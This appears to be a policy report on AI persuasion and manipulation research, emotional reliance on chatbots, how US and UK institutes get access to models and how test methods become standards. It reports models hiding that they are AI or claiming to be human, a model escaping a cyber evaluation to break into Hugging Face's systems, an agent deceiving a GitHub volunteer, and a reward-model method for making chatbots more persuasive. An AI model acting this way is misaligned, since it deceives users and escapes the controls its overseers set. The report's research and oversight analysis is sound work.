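Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) described them in a July preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and *Science* published the study in December 2025.

Participants first rated their agreement with a political position, such as a policy on housing or immigration, by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for that position, and answered the same questions again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. If the control group ended at 50 and the others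 at 59, the effect would be nine points, which is a difference in average agreement and not the percentage of people who changed sides.

The study covered 707 positions. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
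| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open-source models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second AI model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model from August 2024. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a highly persuasive model without going through a big developer or its safeguards.

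The result on personal information goes against a common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. But the models had only survey answers and basic facts such as age and political party, and tailoring might work better for a company that holds years of a user's private conversations.

Models were more persuasive when told to use information than when told to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation, though not necessarily true, was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

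The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of those claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 per cent when the instructions called for facts and 78 per cent otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points and almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

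False claims do not seem to make AI models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, making models more truthful would leave people better informed but might not make the models much less persuasive.

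One month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Contests with expert persuaders

The first study did not show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations and newer models. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

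| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's advantage but did not eliminate it. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally the AI answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, so it may be smaller in a spoken conversation.

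In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. This is evidence that the AI can affect behaviour as well as opinion, though very little money was at stake. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

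Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on opinions also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

This research could help someone build a more persuasive model, since the reward model in the first study learned from records of earlier conversations. The institute does not share most of its transcripts with outsiders, partly for this reason and partly because they contain personal data.

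### From a survey to an election

For a 13-point effect to decide an election, voters would have to come across the chatbot, keep talking to it, change their minds, stay persuaded until polling day and then vote accordingly. In the experiments, the researchers ensured the first two steps by recruiting and paying the participants.

If a campaign got 2 per cent of an electorate to have one such conversation, an immediate effect of 12.9 points on those people would average 0.26 points across the electorate. If only 1.9 points remained by polling day, the average would be 0.04 points, which could matter only in an extremely close race. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

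Some research examines outcomes closer to voting. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, describes experiments in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. These figures measure stated preferences between candidates, not votes cast.

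The main obstacle to persuading voters with chatbots is reaching them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But it concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat, because it is hard to get many voters to talk to them. Political scientists argue more broadly in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

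This argument is weaker for chatbots that people already use. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a survey from around Britain's 2024 election, which found that the equivalent of 13 per cent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In a separate trial with 2,858 people, those who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive. AISI concluded that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". The trial involved short sessions with a few models, and it measured knowledge, which a chatbot can improve while also pushing its user towards one side.

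The evidence so far shows that AI can change opinions in a single conversation, but not that it has changed the result of an election. A company or government that controls a popular chatbot seems better placed to influence an election than a campaign that has to find an audience first.

### Emotional bonds with chatbots

A user who feels attached to a chatbot may talk to it every day and trust what it tells them. UK AISI reports that more than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31 per cent of regular users turn to it for personal and emotional support. These figures measure how common the practice is, but not how much of it is harmful. The institute also found that negative posts on a forum for users of the companion app CharacterAI spiked when the service went down, and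 that some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post there are probably more attached than most users.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher among people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions than among those who talked to the avoiding versions. The effect was greatest at moderate settings, so a chatbot can increase this interest without being extremely affectionate. But on average, the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they said goodbye to the AI, a behavioural sign of attachment.

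Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often start getting emotional support from AI by accident, while using a general-purpose chatbot for a task. They found that good experiences made people more inclined to seek support from AI and less inclined to seek it from other people. Rules that apply only to companion apps would not cover this use of general-purpose chatbots.

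Evidence that chatbots replace human company is thinner. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 72 transcripts of companion chats and found users treating the AI as an authority on their feelings, for instance by asking whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. Only five transcripts included users saying they had no need to talk to others. However, transcripts are weak evidence on this question because people may stop calling their friends without telling the chatbot.

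### Influence that people do not notice

Researchers can study unnoticed influence by comparing people's impressions with a record of what the AI did, since people cannot report influence they did not notice. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match). Warning people to watch for false claims would therefore probably not protect them much.

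An AI can also mislead people about what it is. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person may trust its advice too much or fall for a scam. In June 2026 the UK institute published a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. Failure to admit this is easier to define than manipulation in general, because the question has a correct answer and laws in the EU and California require disclosure.

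The researchers first asked 503 people in Britain when they had been unsure whether they were talking to a human. They also read discussions on Reddit, and grouped the situations into customer service, deception such as dating scams, and AI companionship. Then 784 people from 49 countries wrote or spoke 3,152 messages in five languages, showing what they would say to find out. People asked directly in only 31 per cent of the messages. In others, they tested the speaker by requesting a video call, or asked a personal question such as "Are you married?"

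In its main test, *RealityTest* (2026) gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about whether to disclose that it was AI, and then asked it one of the direct questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 per cent across the 17 text models and from 10 to 57 per cent across the six speech models. Rates differed widely even within one company, with GPT-4o at 13 per cent and GPT-5.1 at 86. Models disclosed less often in the deception scenarios, where the user has the most to lose.

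Evasive answers also count as failures to disclose, so a low score does not mean that a model usually lied. The wording of the question affected the results more than the choice of model did, so a test with only a few standard questions could rank models wrongly.

The researchers also instructed six of the best performers, in one sentence, never to say they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which disclosed nearly 90 per cent of the time when given no role, fell to under 5 per cent. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne likewise found that all eight models he tested hid their identity when told to. Seven also claimed to be human when this helped with their task, without being told to. A company that deploys a model can therefore undo much of its developer's work on honesty, and a rule that applied only to developers would not prevent this.

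### Manipulation as a means to another harm

Institutes treat manipulation as a harm in itself when it undermines people's ability to make up their own minds. It can also lead to other harms. For example, a criminal might use a chatbot to talk an employee into giving up a password, or an AI system might deceive the people who are supposed to oversee it.

To study these skills safely, the UK institute designed a game in which a detective chats with another player to work out their gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. An AI can take either role, which lets researchers compare its ability to read and mislead people with that of human players. A high score would be only a warning sign, because guessing a stranger's gender is very different from persuading a security engineer to ignore an alarm.

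The average effect matters less in an attack on a company than in an election, because the attacker may need to fool only one person. If a message had a 2 per cent chance of working on each of 100 employees, independently, the chance that at least one would fall for it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A company can protect itself by requiring two people to approve a sensitive change, but there is no similar check on a voter's opinion.

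### The American focus on foreign influence

The US centre's published functions cover malign foreign influence but not manipulation of the public in general. It has tested how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives, whereas the British experiments measure whether people change their minds. A model that often repeats the party line could still persuade fewer people than one that rarely does. To measure the models' effect on opinion, the centre would need to assign people at random to different models and compare their opinions afterwards.

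## How institutes get access to models and how independent they are

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but before that only the developer can supply it. British and American developers do this voluntarily, while the EU AI Office can legally require them to provide information. An institute without such powers depends on companies for access and on ministers for money and staff, and both may have reasons to dislike its findings.

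### What a test before release requires

Testers distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they send prompts to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect and alter its weights. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as a view of some of the model's internal activity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt these terms, and that security concerns should not stop safety-critical tests. Security and thorough testing conflict to some extent, because deeper access lets testers learn more about a model but also increases what could be stolen.

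The testers also need to know which safeguards the developer has installed. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the refusal could come from its training or from a separate filter, and the developer would have to strengthen each differently. Capability tests require a version without the filters, which ordinary customers can't get.

The less time testers have with a model, the less they can find. Rare misbehaviour may take thousands of runs to detect, and at 100 runs a day, 3,000 runs would take a month. The developer then needs time to fix any problem, and the testers need time to check the fix. If testing ends the day before release, the institute can still warn the public, but its findings are unlikely to change the model.

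The last requirement is permission to publish. A report could reveal trade secrets or a weakness that criminals could use, so a developer is likely to want to read it first. The UK government says its institute tests models before and after release and works with companies to strengthen safeguards. When this work is private, outsiders can't tell what the institute found or whether the company acted on it.

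### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

The UK institute's early access to models goes back to the Bletchley summit, where leading companies agreed to testing before release. In 2024, after reports that some companies had not honoured the agreement, MPs asked the government to list the models the institute had tested, summarise the findings and say whether developers had made changes or refused to, according to Computer Weekly. They also asked which models the institute had been unable to access, and why.

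Two years later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a more favourable account. He told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that companies including Google DeepMind were giving the institute their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Its successor signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The successor also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says this will support evaluations when the government buys AI. A company that wants a federal contract has a commercial reason to cooperate.

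A company breaks no law by refusing a voluntary test. The institute can wait for the release and test the public version, or download the weights if the company publishes them. Any fix then comes after customers and criminals have started using the model, and the institute may never get a version without filters. It could publicise the refusal, but it would then be criticising a company whose next model it hopes to test.

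### The unpublished American framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order says it does not create a licensing requirement. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released the text by 10 September, CBS News reported. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

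Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, who sees the results, what happens if a test goes badly, or whether a company may show its model to a foreign institute during the American review.

The government's other actions raise doubts about how voluntary the framework is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. By mid-July it was deciding which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private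 companies.

Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Public evidence doesn't show that every developer needs permission, but a company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models has a strong reason to accept a nominally voluntary test.

### How Britain lost early access

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

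The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But the order of testing can matter as much as a ban, because if the American review took up all the time before release, British testers would get the model no earlier than its customers.

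Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. OpenAI would not comment on the request.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the institute probably went without that company's newest models for longer.

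The episode exposed a weakness in the British arrangement that had little to do with the institute's relations with the companies. The institute needs the developer's consent for access to a model and, in practice, Washington's as well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

### Who runs the US centre

The US centre doesn't face the same obstacle, but its leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. His replacement resigned after a few months. When the story ran, the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

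The White House had meanwhile become more involved. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The two were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

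In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement of informal reporting. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials and describe control moving towards the White House, but neither establishes that the centre has formally left NIST.

Cairncross was helping to manage the American testers while his office asked companies, in September, to keep new models from the British ones. The centre's managers therefore also had to pursue the administration's wider aims, including keeping an American lead in AI, though this doesn't mean that Cairncross influenced any test result.

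### What the centre stopped publishing

The Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. However, the centre's publications in 2026 are inconsistent with a complete halt.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
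| May | Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model test |
| July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model test |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Model test |
| August | Congress begins asking about missing reports | |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Model test |
| October | Practices for incident readiness | Guidance |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports the halt | |
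| 24 November | Draft practices for evaluating uplift | Guidance |

The centre published no model assessments between 23 July and 17 September, and Congress began asking questions during that gap. It then published one on GLM-5.3, and NIST had listed no others by late November. The centre kept publishing guidance, both shortly before the Associated Press story and about two weeks after it. The statement that it had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad, although its public model assessments seem to have paused again after September.

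Which models the centre assesses matters more than these gaps. Since it took the name CAISI in June 2025, every model assessment on NIST's list has focused on Chinese systems, with American models included as comparisons. The list's latest entry for a joint pre-release test with Britain dates from around the end of 2024. The centre has agreements with the main American developers, but few results from them are public. Congress may have been asking about this lack of public results.

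### Could findings be muted?

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of a changed finding, so the concern is about incentives. An official who reports to the president's staff has reason to hesitate before publishing bad news about a company the president wants to promote.

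Dependence on companies creates a similar incentive, since an institute that embarrasses a developer may wait longer for access to that developer's next model. Even so, the UK institute's report on the July 2026 incident named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved. The US centre's harshest public findings, by contrast, concern Chinese models. Most of these had downloadable weights, so the centre could test them without their developers' cooperation.

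Supporters of a closer link to the White House argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, though the money had not arrived by November. British experience supports the argument better. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and had offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. It also said that the Budget had allocated another £500 million to purposes including testing frontier AI and protecting public services from cyber-attacks, but it did not give the institute's share.

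Burnham had also asked the institute to publish its directors' November letter. But a prime minister could instead prefer to keep such a letter private, and the institute has no legal independence to protect a decision to publish it.

The case for confidentiality is stronger than the case for ministerial control. A developer may share a model earlier, and discuss its weaknesses more openly, if it trusts the testers to keep quiet. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Reporting a flaw privately gives the developer a chance to fix it before criminals learn of it.

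That reasoning justifies delaying publication and removing dangerous details, but not withholding results permanently. The government could answer most of the questions MPs asked in 2024 without explaining how to attack a model. A public list could show which models the institute had tested, which it had failed to get access to, and whether the developer had made changes. Readers would still have to trust the institute's technical judgement, but they could see whether companies were cooperating.

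Independence also depends on who moves between government and the companies. In a September letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Commons science committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, would remain chair of the public research funder ARIA while taking what she called a global lobbying role with Anthropic. She considered this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards were in place. ARIA is separate from the institute, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the two to plan research together, so ARIA's ties to a developer could also matter to the institute.

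### Is the UK institute fit for purpose?

The interruption in September intensified a long-running argument about whether Britain should compel companies to cooperate. On 13 October, two days after the reported American reversal, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute. They then heard from the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Ten days later, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

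In 2025, the campaign group ControlAI proposed turning the institute into a regulator that could oversee frontier models and enforce safety standards. Companies that refused a test would then face consequences. But developers might become more guarded with testers who could punish them, and the institute would have to judge companies on evidence it had persuaded them to share. The government could avoid some of this conflict by giving the powers to a separate regulator, which could order developers to submit models to the institute.

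Compulsory testing before release would still come too late for some dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during its own cyber evaluation, its models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month Meta reported that a misconfigured test by the security firm Irregular had let one of Meta's models exploit a vulnerability in an outside service. Both incidents happened during testing and did not depend on a public release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accordingly listed weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models as a gap separate from the lack of access powers.

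Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's private testing industry. It could develop its testing software, Inspect, into a common tool and help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that meet them. This would make the institute useful even when a developer or a foreign government withheld a model, though it would not help Britain find out what that model could do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate.

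The institute is well suited to research, advising ministers and helping willing developers, but it cannot guarantee that Britain will see a dangerous model in time. Anyone who expects it to do so has good reason to call for legal powers, though even those would not bind the US government.

### An independent clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to reduce companies' influence over private testers. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by firms they choose. Government institutes are an exception, but the claim fairly describes much of the private market. A developer that picks its own auditor can avoid those known to be strict, which gives every auditor a reason to be lenient.

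The proposed federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, and developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. The clearinghouse would choose the auditor for each audit, so a developer could not drop a firm for reporting serious problems. The fees would also support new audit firms, which might otherwise struggle to find customers.

Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, also called for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts when she spoke to the Associated Press about the US centre. The proposal partly addresses the concern about partisanship by having private firms run the tests instead of a government body. But it keeps the clearinghouse under federal oversight, and Siegel Singh and her co-author warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A president who wanted to protect a favoured company might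 press the clearinghouse to accredit lenient auditors.

The auditors would also need the same access, time and information as an institute, and they might lack the classified knowledge to test for weapons risks. Because the system is opt-in, a developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless a law or a large customer required an audit.

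## How test methods become standards

Two auditors who test the same model in different ways can reach different verdicts, so audits need agreed methods. An institute can develop and recommend a method, but the method becomes a standard only when a recognised body approves it by consensus. The table shows the usual route, although a method can skip stages or return to earlier ones.

| Stage | What happens | Time it takes |
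|---|---|---|
| Research result | A team builds a test and publishes what it found | No fixed time |
| Shared practice | Other testers try the method and agree how to run it | Seven months from meeting to guide in the institutes' latest case |
| Government guidance | An agency publishes a draft, takes comments and revises it | 39 to 90 days for each round of comments on recent NIST drafts |
| Proposal | A committee votes on whether to start work | Three months |
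| Drafting | A working group writes the text and the committee seeks consensus | Often more than a year |
| Ballot | ISO members vote on the draft, and sometimes again on the final text | Three to five months |
| Publication | ISO and IEC sell the text and later revise it | A revision typically every five years |
| Adoption | Companies, buyers or lawmakers begin to use it | No fixed time |
| Certification | An auditor checks an organisation or product against it | Repeated at intervals |

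ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A committee that took up a test method when GLM-5.2 came out would therefore publish its standard in mid-2029. By then, Z.ai would have released about 18 more models if it kept up the two-month gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), written for a NIST project, describes AI standardisation as a "trailing edge function" because companies can put a technology on the market before any standard for it exists.

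The delay harms a list of test questions more than it harms a rule about procedure. A benchmark stops being useful once all the leading models score near the top, and developers may have trained their models on published questions. A rule that testers must report how many attempts a model was given would still make sense in 2029. Committees would therefore do better to standardise how testers choose, run and report tests than the questions themselves.

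### Who writes standards in the United States

The US centre is part of NIST, so its test methods can become government guidance within the same agency. Private organisations handle the next stage, which is turning guidance into standards. ANSI, a private non-profit body, represents the United States in ISO, and industry leads most of the drafting. NIST contributes research, experts and suggested text. This arrangement brings in people who know what is practical, but it also gives AI companies influence over tests that their own products may have to pass.

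Some of the centre's recent work is at the research stage. In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a study of the statistics of benchmark scores. It used data from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks to demonstrate generalised linear mixed models, which can treat differences between questions as a separate source of variation. In many cases, this method estimated the uncertainty in a score more precisely than the usual techniques. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

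To move from guidance to a standards committee faster, NIST has begun writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with outside contributors and then submits to a standards body as a starting point. The first two topics were testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. NIST took comments on an outline of the testing draft until 12 September 2025. It wants the document to help people choose suitable tests for a particular system, and to fit with current and future ISO and IEC standards on AI testing. In May 2026, NIST still described submitting zero drafts as a future step.

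### The renamed consortium

The testing draft now belongs to a task group in the NIST AI Consortium, which was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until 29 May 2026. NIST announced the consortium in 2023, and more than 280 organisations joined. Its members include Boeing, Cisco, the Center for AI Safety and the American arm of BSI, the British standards body. NIST now wants it to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and to promote the use of American AI. FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing trend away from safety.

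The list of task groups partly supports that description. Besides the group on zero drafts, there are groups on assessing risks and impacts, gaps in evaluation science, and documentation templates. Another, run with the intelligence research agency IARPA, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models, so that intelligence analysts can rely on them. But NIST also restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which covers misuse of AI for weapons. No group is dedicated to loss of control or manipulation.

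### NIST AI 800-2

The centre's work on automated benchmarks reached the stage of draft guidance in less than a year. An automated benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks, and a program grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, numbered AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI systems, and it draws on the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with American developers.

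The draft has three parts and a glossary. The first part covers defining exactly what to measure, such as whether a model can find flaws in software, and picking a benchmark that measures it. The second covers running the test, including wording the prompts, setting the number of attempts at each task, and checking the test itself for bugs. The third covers analysis and reporting, which includes estimating the uncertainty in the score, sharing enough detail for others to check it, and claiming no more than the result supports. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

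The number of attempts alone can change a result a great deal. If a model solves a certain kind of task in 40 per cent of attempts, its expected score is 40 per cent with one attempt and 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³) with the best of three. The American and Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 differed in this way, so readers could not compare the two scores directly.

The centre did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the known ones are those that commenters posted themselves. These may not be typical. AI developers, for instance, may have submitted comments without posting them.

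Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) addresses reliability. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They argued that accuracy tests do not measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and fails harmlessly.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. If each completes 70 per cent of its tasks, they would get similar scores on a single run. But one might always fail the same three tasks in ten, so its operator can learn which tasks not to give it. The other might have a 70 per cent chance on every task, in which case its probability of completing a given task five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

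The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but went wrong when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers called these findings preliminary because they were based on few benchmarks. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, to have testers report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and to treat transcripts as necessary for judging an agent's safety. The UK institute's July 2026 incident supports the last request, because a score would not have revealed that an agent was deceiving a volunteer on GitHub.

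The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups wanted NIST to add tests for discrimination. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they describe an attempt to apply the draft to language models that recommend houses and might steer buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to their race. The groups concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the tester chooses what to measure, and that a well-run test can still miss such steering. They asked for checks on whether a model treats people differently when only their protected group differs, and for new benchmarks in housing, lending, employment and other fields.

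NFHA's trial also found practical problems that apply to tests on any subject. Manual checks found invented answers and faulty prompts that automatic scoring had missed. A company could also withdraw the AI model that graded the answers, which would break the test. NIST can accept advice on these problems without taking sides on civil rights. The request about discrimination is harder to accept, because the White House had already told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

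*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group called The Box Commons, mainly argues that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results, and that NIST should say how to run an evaluation when a certificate depends on it. A developer has more reason to train for a test when passing it lowers its insurance premiums, so test methods that work well in research may need extra protection, such as secret questions.

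### From American draft to international guide

In December 2025 the centre hosted the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. NIST said the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's efforts, including the draft. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers that builds on AI 800-2 and still cites the January draft.

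The guide goes further than AI 800-2 on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It advises testers to always grade models in the same way, but says they may need to prompt them differently. Identical prompts are fair for comparing how models respond to a given prompt, but they can be misleading as a test of what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The guide also has a section on debugging, the step that corrected the first Japanese result for GLM-5.3.

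The guide leaves out much of the work on the three risks in this report. It does not cover attempts to defeat safeguards, uplift studies or tests of how models tend to behave, and its practices apply only partly to agents. Institutes rely on these methods to study misuse and loss of control, and manipulation research needs human volunteers. The institutes have thus agreed first on the tests that are easiest to automate. That is a sensible place to start, but the methods that matter most for these risks are further from becoming standards.

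NIST has begun to fill some of the gaps, for example with SP 2400-801, its November draft on uplift. But a draft can take a long time to finalize. NIST was still taking comments on its misuse guidance, AI 800-1, more than seven months after the first draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute, *Guidelines*, 2024).

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 the centre launched a programme for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to help industry develop standards and strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. A protocol is a set of rules that lets programs exchange information. Without common protocols, an agent that can use one company's calendar might not be able to use another's.

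NIST used the word "leadership" for its aim in the standards bodies. It also wrote of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", but that phrase refers to the technology, and accounts of the initiative can easily misstate its political aim by confusing the two. Dominance would be difficult at ISO in any case, since each country has one vote. A country can still gain influence by sending more experts and arriving with a finished text, which is one attraction of zero drafts.

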